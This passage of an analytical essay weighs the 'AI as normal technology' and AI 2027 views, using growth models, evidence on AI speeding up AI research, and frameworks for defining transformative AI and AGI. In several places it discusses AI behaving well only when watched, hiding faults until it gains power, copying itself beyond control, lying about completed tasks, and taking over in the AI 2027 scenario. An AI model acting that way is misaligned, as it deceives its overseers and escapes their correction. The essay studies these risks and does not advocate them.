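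Newman offers two replies on behalf of the other side. An AI that became superb at programming in the laboratory might also have learned to plan and correct itself, and could then learn other kinds of work with little practice. AI might also adapt to existing jobs, whereas earlier technologies required firms to redesign jobs around them. Some firms would adopt AI despite the obstacles, much as Uber disregarded taxi laws, and could then drive more cautious competitors out of business.

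*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares typical model designs and typical public collections of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025, by training small models on different combinations of the two. Better data cut the computing power needed to reach the same performance by a factor of 12, while better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. So a laboratory cut off from new data would lose what has been the larger source of progress. But part of the improvement in data came from better ways to extract and filter text from the web, which is laboratory work. The experiment also covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

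Learning through use is slow only when the results arrive slowly. A coding agent can test within minutes whether its program runs, but a drug company may wait years to learn whether a treatment prolongs life. This suggests that AI will improve at very different speeds in different industries, so a single forecast of how long it will take to spread may not be very useful.

Newman reduces the normal technology view to "one prediction and one choice". The prediction is that AI will not quickly become so general and intelligent that it stops behaving like past technologies. The choice is to keep people supervising AI even when it is tempting to remove them. Evidence about research can help assess the prediction, but the choice depends on what firms and governments do.

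### When output could accelerate

The economic argument for very fast growth assumes that AI can replace human labour in every task. At present, machines need workers. If capital earns a third of income, which is a standard assumption, a country that doubles its machines and buildings but not its workforce gets only about 26% more output, because 2 to the power of ⅓ is 1.26. If AI could do all the workers' jobs, the country could double its labour too by building more computers and robots. Output would then double, and firms could use part of it to build still more machines.

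Suppose every $100 of machines, including AI, produces $50 of goods a year, firms reinvest 40% of that in more machines, and $5 worth of machines wears out. The stock of machines then grows by $20 minus $5, or 15% a year. If AI research doubles what each machine can produce, reinvestment rises to $40 and growth to 35%. Growth speeds up as the technology improves, until something else, such as energy or land, runs short.

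The argument changes if people still have to do some of the work. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI can do a share *s* of the work instantly, while the rest takes as long as before. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of:

1 / (1 − *s*)

With *s* = 0.9, ten days of human work remain, so the project finishes ten times sooner. With *s* = 0.99, one day remains, so it finishes 100 times sooner. The next table also includes cases where the AI is fast but not instantaneous.

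| Share of the work AI does | AI 10 times as fast as people | AI 100 times as fast | AI instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Once AI does 90% of the work at a hundred times human speed, further speed adds little, but each additional task it learns adds a lot. The ceiling in this table will therefore hold for decades if a few tasks cannot be automated in that time, but if AI learns nearly all of them, the ceiling will rise faster and faster as *s* approaches 1 and disappear when *s* reaches it.

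The formula assumes that the tasks go together in fixed proportions, as left and right shoes do. Economists usually allow some substitution. In 2017 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this approach to AI, drawing on William Baumol's earlier work on industries where productivity rises slowly. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, describes how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. It is 0 for shoes, and tasks with a value below 1 are poor substitutes. In a simple model where AI does its share of tasks in unlimited amounts and all the workers move to the remaining ones, output can rise at most by a factor of:

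(1 / (1 − *s*))^(1 / (1 − σ))

When σ is 0, the limit is the same as before. When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 2, so the limit is 100 for *s* = 0.9 and 10,000 for *s* = 0.99. When σ is 1 or more, there is no limit. Even with a bottleneck, the economy could therefore become many times larger than today's. But it could not keep growing at that pace, because output levels off near the limit unless AI takes over further tasks or people become more productive at the remaining ones.

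Falling prices would also limit how much AI raises total output. As AI made some things extremely cheap, people would spend a growing share of their income on the rest. This has already happened with farming. American farms produce far more than they did in 1900, but food has become cheaper relative to incomes and farming is now a tiny part of the economy, so doubling farm productivity again would add little to total output. The same could happen to programming or accounting if AI made them nearly free while nursing and construction still needed people.

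AI would have the skill to do some of the remaining tasks, but patients may prefer a human nurse, and a law may require a human judge. In such cases a society partly chooses the value of *s*, and that choice might slow growth.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

AI research is the most important place to look for acceleration, because better AI could help produce better AI. The work is mostly digital, and the laboratories can adopt their own products without waiting for customers. By late 2026, the evidence from the leading laboratories was mixed.

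Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

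The next month DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to disagree. In *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, Faridi (2026) reports that he told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, was a significant factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The two statements could both be true, because easy ideas run out and a laboratory may need more and more help from AI just to keep up its old pace. The October report deserves more weight because it included measurements, whereas an executive has reason to make the company's methods sound advanced. However, the report covers a slightly earlier period.

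The clearest sign of acceleration comes from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on extensive access to the company's internal data, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. It also reports that progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that METR would not have been surprised if the true overall speedup were 1.3 or 3.

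METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot easily check this because Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread on LessWrong. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason, and Anthropic's did the same about a year later. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from training models to reason, but later. If AI agents had sped up research a second time, one might expect the most advanced models to improve four times as fast as before 2024, and they are not. Epoch AI (2026), which publishes the index, found that the highest score had risen by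 about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. This is a serious alternative, though METR saw internal data that nostalgebraist did not.

If METR is right, AI must have helped Anthropic's researchers far more than a doubling suggests. Cotra (2026) reaches this conclusion in three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

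1. Progress comes from more computing power as well as from better methods. If better methods used to supply half of it, they must now advance three times as fast to double the total, since ½ × 3 + ½ = 2. If they supplied two thirds, they must advance 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up AI caused, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
2. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as researchers, and experiments need computing power. If the two matter equally, the gain in research labour has to be the square of the gain in methods, or about 4 to 9.
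3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps 10.

Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12. Cotra compares a tenfold gain to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, and she thinks the gain could compound very quickly. But the calculation also illustrates the bottleneck argument, because a tenfold gain in labour only doubles progress when computing power is scarce.

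A related calculation tests how much such bottlenecks limit output. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. If half of their work had been something other than coding, and each piece of code still required the same amount of that other work, faster coding could at most have doubled the amount of code. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) takes the eightfold rise as evidence that the balance between coding and other work is more flexible than that. Kwa argues that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher achieves, but notes that others at METR disagree. The extra code may also be worth less than the code people wrote when writing it took more effort.

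OpenAI's data show a much sharper change. In November the company published the *log-perplexity* of its models, a measure of how well they predict text after the first stage of training. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". Log-perplexity is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over many words or pieces of words. A model that gave every correct word a 25% chance would score 1.39, and one that gave each 50% would score 0.69, so lower is better.

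*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) compares the loss of 13 models on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model assigned to the correct word rose by about 2% a year before February 2026 and by about 17% a year afterwards.

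Ordinary human research, rather than AI, could have caused the jump if it was delayed and then applied together with more computing power. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model released around the time of the change as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If this explanation is right, the rate should slow again once OpenAI has caught up, whereas a speed-up caused by AI should continue.

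The measurement has weaknesses too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces, which could distort comparisons with the oldest models, and that the company admits its sample of code was small. OpenAI's figures show almost no improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although users saw enormous progress in those years. Most of that progress came from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems. Perplexity leaves out that stage, an objection Kaplan (2026) also raises in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

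The broader indexes of capability show no similar break, so a sevenfold change in predicting text has not yet brought an equal change in what the best models can do. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Overall, AI is likely speeding up research at Anthropic, but the evidence is much weaker for the industry.

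### The limits outside the laboratory

Narayanan and Kapoor replied before most of this evidence existed. They think outside obstacles would keep even a self-improving AI from becoming superintelligent. In 2025 they also thought AI developers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. METR's findings at Anthropic make that judgement look too confident, but their argument about outside obstacles does not depend on it.

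Faster research first speeds up the invention of methods. A new model still has to be made into a reliable product, and people have to learn to use it and reorganise their work. Narayanan and Kapoor find that AI often speeds up parts of a job that earlier technology had already made efficient, while regulation or another outside constraint holds up the rest. They add that competition can absorb the gain in law and scientific research. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write three times as many pages, the dispute is no closer to a fair result.

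According to Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR reported no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop research from accelerating further, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of them. Even if METR is right, its finding concerns a company whose staff are keen to use AI and can change how they work without asking a regulator. It is weak evidence of how quickly a hospital or a court could do the same.

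But more capable AI would weaken some of the outside limits. It would be more reliable, and people would need less training to use a system that could work out what they wanted. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

Laws, habits and institutions would probably be the slowest to change, but new firms can avoid some of the delay. An accountancy firm that starts with AI agents has no old departments to reorganise, and if it charges half as much, its competitors will have to adapt or lose their clients. A new hospital could also be designed around AI, but it would still need a licence, insurers willing to pay it, and patients willing to be treated there.

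## Whether a position between the two analogies is coherent

By late 2026 AI fitted neither analogy well. Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, largely with AI's help, but a hospital or a court still had to change its rules and routines before it could make much use of the models. Prominent people on both sides deny that there is a coherent position between electricity and a second species, although these facts naturally suggest one.

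### The AI 2027 scenario

The best-known forecast on the species side is *AI 2027*, which Alexander, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and two colleagues published in April 2025. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) summarises it as a story in which AI agents become better than humans at virtually every task within two years, and the United States and China enter an arms race marked by corporate espionage. Readers can choose between two endings. In one, the leading American company keeps racing and its AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down, and a mediocre control system helps people survive long enough to build safer AI.

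The whole scenario depends on a loop in which AI does AI research and so produces better AI researchers. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, names the AI laboratories, the government and the military as the adopters that matter most to the group's forecast. It argues that the most aggressive users will set the pace, so hospitals could be slow to adopt AI without affecting the scenario much.

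According to an article in Second Thoughts, the scenario's forecasters reported at one point that progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. They estimated that AI was speeding up AI research by only 17% of what they had expected by then. The second figure matters more, because AI speeding up its own development is what makes the scenario differ from the history of electricity.

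### Two arguments against the middle

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that anyone who mixes their view with *AI 2027* risks ending up with an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Each view is a theory of how technology changes society, and its forecasts follow from that theory.
2. The two theories contradict each other.
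3. Someone who takes some forecasts from each will therefore rely on assumptions that contradict each other.

They add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

This does catch some bad compromises. Suppose an official expects superintelligence in 2030, because AI will automate research, but plans a thirty-year retraining programme, because new technologies always spread slowly. The official needs to explain why a superintelligence would not speed up its own adoption. Averaging dates is no better. If one theory implies a transformation in 2030 and the other in 2080, neither gives any reason to expect it in 2055.

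The third step is too strong, though. Forecasts from rival theories can both be true, since AI might meet few obstacles in a laboratory and many in a hospital. A person may also be unsure which theory is right. Someone who gives the *AI 2027* scenario a 30% chance does not expect a world 30% of the way to superintelligence, and can prepare for both outcomes without contradiction.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest that their view may already be the moderate position some people want. They say that the effects they expect on jobs are towards the aggressive end of what economists predict. *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises their view on similar grounds. Narayanan had described a future in which chief executives could leave most of their big decisions to AI, and the post objects that such a system would be close to AGI and hardly "normal".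 A reader replied that many narrow tools could together do the same job. So the normal technology view is moderate about how much AI will change but at the optimistic end on control.

Some people who expect superintelligence reject the middle for a different reason. They argue:

1. AI progress will either stop before AI can do everything people can do, or it will not.
2. AI that can do everything people can do will replace human labour and judgement in every field, including research and politics.
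3. AI that does AI research will soon become superintelligent.
4. Superintelligence would transform the laws, jobs and institutions on which today's plans depend.

They conclude that AI will either stall or change everything. They criticize campaigners who predict that AGI will make meat grown from cells very cheap but that farm lobbies will still get it banned. That forecast assumes AI will be brilliant at biology but have no effect on politics, which is the sort of hodgepodge Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind.

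The first premise is true of any technology, but it doesn't specify how fast progress will be. Progress that never stops could still take fifty years to reach the human level in every task. The argument also omits the case where AI does most but not all human work, and the remaining tasks can hold back the whole economy. The third premise is the most doubtful, because faster research at Anthropic has not yet produced anything like an explosion.

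Even the AI Futures Project does not predict a sudden jump. It compares AI's growth to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep but continuous. A continuous path from today's AI to superintelligence has to pass through intermediate stages. If those stages last eight months, a government might manage to pass one emergency law, whereas over thirty years it could train a generation of inspectors and rewrite its labour laws twice.

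### Four combinations of speed and control

Narayanan and Kapoor warn about mixing, but they also say in the guide that readers can accept their economic claims without their safety claims, or the reverse. The economic argument is that better AI will not remove the obstacles to adoption. The safety argument is that people can control AI without aligning it. The two arguments overlap little, but both assume that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible. Anyone who rejects that assumption can still accept one of the conclusions, but will need a different argument for it.

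The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepts the economic half. He notes that growth in the American economy is average, unemployment is below 5% and radiologists' employment is still rising. He is much more worried about safety, and suggests that AI may justify extraordinary rules on what companies can sell. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose such rules in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), but they agree that the economic and safety questions are separate. They point out that an attacker, unlike a company, does not have to reorganise before gaining much from AI.

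The table combines the two questions. "Control" here means preventing AI from doing catastrophic harm, whether the AI acts on its own or a person misuses it.

| | Control is easy | Control is hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow adoption** | The normal technology view | Ordinary economy, serious danger (close to Thompson's view) |
| **Fast adoption** | Upheaval, with people in charge | *AI 2027* |

If adoption is slow and AI is easy to control, a hospital might finish reorganising around AI in 2045. Its staff would mostly supervise systems that stop when they reach a set limit, and voters would argue about wages and who owns the AI companies.

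If adoption is slow but control is hard, most offices in 2045 still use AI mainly for drafting and checking, and the economy grows at its usual rate. Meanwhile, a criminal gang uses a public model to shut down a city's water supply, and the leading laboratories cannot tell whether their best systems behave well only when someone is watching. No one could foresee either problem from economic statistics.

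If adoption is fast and control is easy, agents take over most office work within five years and do what their owners tell them. Millions of people still lose their jobs before governments have changed taxes and benefits, and the owners become extremely powerful. *AI 2027* describes the last combination, in which AI spreads quickly through the most important institutions and people struggle to control it.

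Speed and control also affect each other. Slow adoption gives engineers time to learn how to control AI, which makes the two familiar views more likely than the two mixed views. But in their original Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. If so, the easier AI is to control, the faster it will spread, which makes the mixed views more likely. This second effect works only if customers can see the problem, because an AI that behaved well until it had a great deal of power would sell as quickly as a safe one.

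Allan Dafoe, who drew attention to structural risks, was more open to combining views. In a 2020 essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, he described perspectives on AI as superintelligence, as an ecology of many different systems, and as a general-purpose technology, and called the three "not mutually exclusive". Someone who mainly fears superintelligence still needs to know what sort of economy and rivalry between states it would emerge into, and the history of general-purpose technologies can help with that. This is a good reason for a planner to study both analogies, but it doesn't show that a single forecast can combine them, since Dafoe is describing what each perspective helps people notice.

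### What the two camps agreed on

In July 2025, people from both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) then set out eleven points of agreement. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who all worked on *AI 2027*, co-wrote the article.

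Their main agreement is about *strong AGI*, which they define as AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. This is stricter than most definitions of AGI. Both camps agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They expect that when AI takes over one task, people will move to others, and when it automates part of research, some other part will hold up progress. They also agree that strong AGI would not be normal if it were developed and deployed within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework would then have failed or stopped being useful.

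They made several predictions about the rest of the decade:

- AI may match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028.
- In 2029 it may still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient departure time, but would not book a flight to London by accident and then lie about having done the job.
- Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. Early that year the world will look much as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to make scientific discoveries independently.
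- AI will eventually be at least as important as the internet.

They also agreed on several policies, including more transparency from AI companies.

They still disagree about what happens later. Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035, each two to four years later than it had been when they published their scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least fifty years. They think developers cannot build strong AGI in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from use in the real world, which would limit how fast it could develop.

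The article describes a normal period, perhaps followed by an abnormal one, but says little about the transition. A footnote gives the *AI 2027* view that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI, especially if AI takes a long time to progress from most jobs to nearly all of them.

Part of that transition may already have begun. The article said that before strong AGI, AI would not be able to work autonomously for long periods. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues replied in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (2026) that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the code nor the records of the run. But they counted the experiment as part of "mounting evidence" that agents can work on some tasks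 for very long periods with little or no help. Language models have also solved important open problems in mathematics, well before 2029. AI therefore has some of the abilities that the article associated with strong AGI but still lacks others.

### Taking the properties apart

Comparing AI to a rival species implies that AI systems have their own goals, can do many kinds of tasks, are more capable than people, need no human upkeep, spread quickly and act with a common purpose. An intermediate case would have only some of these properties.

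*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates AI agents from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. *Autonomy* is how far an agent can act without direction, and *efficacy* is how much it can change its surroundings. *Goal complexity* is how well it can break a large aim into parts and balance them, and *generality* is the range of its tasks. The last row below applies these ratings to a coding agent like those that translated Bun.

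| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Coding agent in 2026 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

A Waymo car is more autonomous than ChatGPT-3.5 but less general, so the dimensions do not rise together. The coding agent gets a 4 for autonomy because it can do all the work in favourable conditions, such as a project with thorough tests, while a person watches for trouble. It gets a 4 for goal complexity because it can divide a translation of half a million lines into parts and put them in order. A 5 for goal complexity would mean it could generate its own goals without limit.

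Its efficacy is harder to rate. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish between simulated, physical, and "mediated" environments, the last being those where an agent affects the world only through people. An agent that deletes a bank's records doesn't fit any of these, because it needs no human intermediary and moves no physical object. They also note that one model's profile can vary greatly with its tools and where it works. The score of 3 applies to an agent confined to one project. With open access to the internet, as in the UK AI Security Institute's test in July 2026, the same agent would deserve a higher score.

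These dimensions cover agency and range of tasks well but leave out most of the other properties in the species comparison. The next table covers all six properties and includes some things that are not AI.

| | Electricity | Corporation | Working dog | Invasive species | Coding agent in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | None | High | Medium | Low | Fairly high |
| Range of tasks | Very wide | Wide | Narrow | Narrow | Fairly wide |
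| Mental ability relative to people | None | Above any one person | Mostly below | Far below | Above in some tasks, below in others |
| Dependence on human upkeep | Total | Total | Partial | None | Total |
| Speed of adoption or spread | Decades | Centuries | Millennia | Years to decades | Years |
| Unity of purpose across copies | None | Medium | Low | Low | Uncertain |

Electricity has fewer of a species' properties than a corporation or a sheepdog does, though it has a very wide range of uses. A corporation can pursue a plan for decades and design an aircraft that no single person could, but it would stop at once if everyone went home. Its branches share an owner, although their managers compete for money and promotion. A sheepdog chooses its own path around the flock while working towards the shepherd's goal. It usually relies on people for food, but dogs can survive without them.

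Cane toads are an invasive species that sugar researchers released in Queensland in 1935 to eat beetles. They have since spread across much of northern Australia. The toads have no plan, do not cooperate and are far less intelligent than people, but people lost control of them because they feed themselves and breed quickly. A species can therefore escape human control without superior intelligence, and an AI that could maintain and copy itself might do so too.

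The coding agent's ability is hard to sum up in one rating because the agent can be excellent on average and still occasionally fail badly. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports that Kapoor, Narayanan and their coauthors propose measuring reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes a similar gap between tidy tasks and messy ones. Researchers have tried to measure this gap by having AI run simulated vending machines and manage a real café, including its staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

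Copies of a model may not act as a single agent. The copies of Claude that translated Bun had the same weights and overall task, yet some discarded one another's work. Nobody knows whether copies would cooperate better if they had a long-term aim of their own.

### Whether the middle would last

Corporations show that something can have some of a species' properties and lack others, so a position between the two analogies is coherent. A corporation has high agency and more ability than any one person, but it depends entirely on people, and the corporate form has lasted for centuries. AI might not keep its present combination of properties for long, though, because gaining one can lead to gaining others.

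Greater ability tends to bring more agency. Customers who trust an agent with an hour's work will soon want to give it a week's, and companies will train it to plan that far ahead. Ability and generality also speed up adoption. The AI Futures Project argues that language models spread faster than older medical software because they resemble human assistants. A hospital had to buy the older tools, install them and train its doctors, while a lawyer can consult a chatbot much like a paralegal. The group cites a study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Like other counts of users, that figure shows that AI is easy to try, not that law firms have reorganised.

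Ability is much less closely linked to independence. An AI that becomes a better mathematician still needs as much electricity and as many people to repair its data centre. Machines that could replace human upkeep would take time to build, even if AI designed them.

The two camps disagree most about whether greater ability would let AI escape control. The AI Futures Project compares ordinary controls with ordinary cybersecurity, such as good passwords and spam filters, which protect a company from most criminals but not from a national intelligence agency. Intelligence agencies also worry about the loyalty of their own staff, because no security system fully protects them from a traitor. The group therefore thinks control suits an early stage, when AI is near the human level. It grants that control might work indefinitely if AI remained weak and had little agency, but doubts that it will.

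Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI should be compared with people who use AI, and they doubt that it will become much more capable than those people. This is a reasonable point about any one AI, but if every strong model had the same hidden fault, using one to monitor another would achieve little.

Dogs have stayed in the middle for thousands of years because, like horses, they never became able to outwit their owners. Corporations have stayed there because people do their thinking. Neither restraint is sure to hold for AI, whose abilities grow every year. The present combination of high agency, high ability and total dependence is therefore coherent, but more likely to be temporary than permanent. People could prolong it by limiting what AI systems may do and continuing to do some essential work themselves. It would last about four years from late 2026 if Kokotajlo's median forecast is right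 and strong AGI ends it, and half a century or more if Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

### Three tests for an intermediate concept

Even four years is long enough for governments and companies to make important decisions, so they could benefit from a concept designed for this stage. It could be a different kind of comparison rather than a midpoint between the two analogies. Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology* proposes one in response to the same two documents. New names for AI are easy to invent, but a useful one should pass three tests.

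A position between the two analogies should predict something that both miss. Describing AI as *a capable agent that depends on people* does this, unlike "part tool and part creature", which predicts nothing in particular. If a dependent agent had long-term aims, it would have reason to keep its operators, customers and suppliers happy, and it would become more dangerous as it needed them less. Electricity has no aims, so that analogy would not lead anyone to predict this, and a simple picture of a hostile rival would lead people to expect open conflict instead.

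People should also be able to observe whether the concept applies. Kapoor and colleagues call for measurements that could distinguish between their two futures before either arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into a warning system for when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field. To check whether an AI is still a dependent agent, an observer could count the steps in making chips, generating power and repairing data centres that still require people. That number should fall gradually and publicly, whereas an AI's aims may stay hidden.

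Finally, the concept should change a decision. A government that thought of AI as electricity would welcome a fully automated chip factory as a gain in productivity. One that thought of AI as a rival species might try to stop anyone from building the most capable models. A government that thought of AI as a capable but dependent agent could allow those models but require that people keep running at least one step in their supply chain.

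## Concepts that define AI by its effects

A planner who finds neither analogy convincing can leave open what AI is and ask what it does. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, took this approach when deciding which problems a grant-making organisation should work on. He defined *transformative AI* as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed definition, under which an AI system qualifies if it can do any one of the following:

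- do everything human scientists do, without their help, to develop a technology that drives such a transition;
- do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or earned more than half of its wages, for about what people cost;
- drive such a transition itself, for example as a system of surveillance or autonomous weapons.

None of this requires consciousness, emotions or most human abilities. An AI that was useless outside chemistry could qualify if its discoveries changed the world enough.

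In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser reports that most people misunderstand the definition. One reason may be that consultants and governments already say AI is "transforming" business and mean something much smaller.

In *AI Governance*, Dafoe presents Karnofsky's definition alongside his own from 2018, which covers AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power". Including power means the definition can cover political changes that don't speed up economic growth. For example, a dictator who used AI to identify every dissident might never face another revolt, even if the economy grew no faster than before. The drawback is that nobody has said how large a change must be to count as radical.

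In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) try to define transformative AI more precisely. They start from change that is *practically irreversible*, meaning that no group could undo it, however motivated. Even the QWERTY keyboard meets that condition, so they also ask how much of life the change affects and how extreme it is. Nuclear weapons permanently changed warfare but not most of daily life, which makes them a model for "narrowly transformative" AI. Electricity is a model for "transformative" AI, and "radically transformative" AI would match the agricultural or industrial revolution.

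Each of these definitions could describe either a technology that people run or a rival that they don't. The examples in the last two columns are invented.

| Definition | Change required | Electricity-like path | Species-like path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | As large as the industrial revolution | Over fifty years, firms hand most of the jobs of 2016 to AI tools | AI agents take over industry and run it for their own ends |
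| Dafoe | Radical, in welfare, wealth or power | Cheap AI diagnosis adds decades to lives in poor countries | AIs become more powerful than any government |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, narrow | Irreversible in one domain | AI tutors replace classroom teaching for good | Self-copying AIs make computer networks permanently unsafe |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, plain | Irreversible in most of life | Every office and hospital comes to depend on AI | People can't switch off the agents that run their firms |
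| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, radical | As large as the industrial revolution | Many separate AI services together do most jobs | One superhuman AI takes control |

In this table, *transformative* refers to two different levels of change. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone apply it to AI that matters as much as electricity did, but they judge that electricity alone changed civilisation less than the industrial revolution, so AI with only that much impact would fall short of Karnofsky's standard. Two officials could therefore agree that AI will be transformative but expect very different amounts of change.

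Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also leave open whether smaller transformations come before radical ones. Steam power had limited uses before it changed whole economies, while nuclear weapons never led directly to broader change. If radical change could come without a smaller transformation first, a government that waited for one as a warning would act too late.

### Grading abilities

Large effects take time to appear, so other researchers grade what AI systems can do. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) separates *performance*, how well a system does a task, from *generality*, how many kinds of task it can do. A chess program has very high performance and almost no generality. The paper's levels for general systems are based on performance across most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

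| Level | Performance on most tasks |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| 3. Expert | In the top 10% of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | In the top 1% of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

"Levels of AGI" treats *autonomy* separately from performance, because people decide how much autonomy to give a system when they deploy it. For example, a hospital could use a Virtuoso system only to advise its doctors. In 2023, the paper rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging overall, although they were already Competent at short essays and simple programming.

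An AI's rating depends heavily on the comparison group. Morris and colleagues compare an AI's legal work with that of people who have legal skills. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) describes a later framework from the same company, which uses a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. An AI could beat most of that sample at law and still be worse than nearly every lawyer. Employers would care more about the comparison with lawyers because, as Todd remarks in *Do we already have AGI?*, they don't fill most jobs with randomly chosen people.

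*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult." It tests systems on ten abilities drawn from a standard theory of human intelligence. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total score of 100 means AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
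| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
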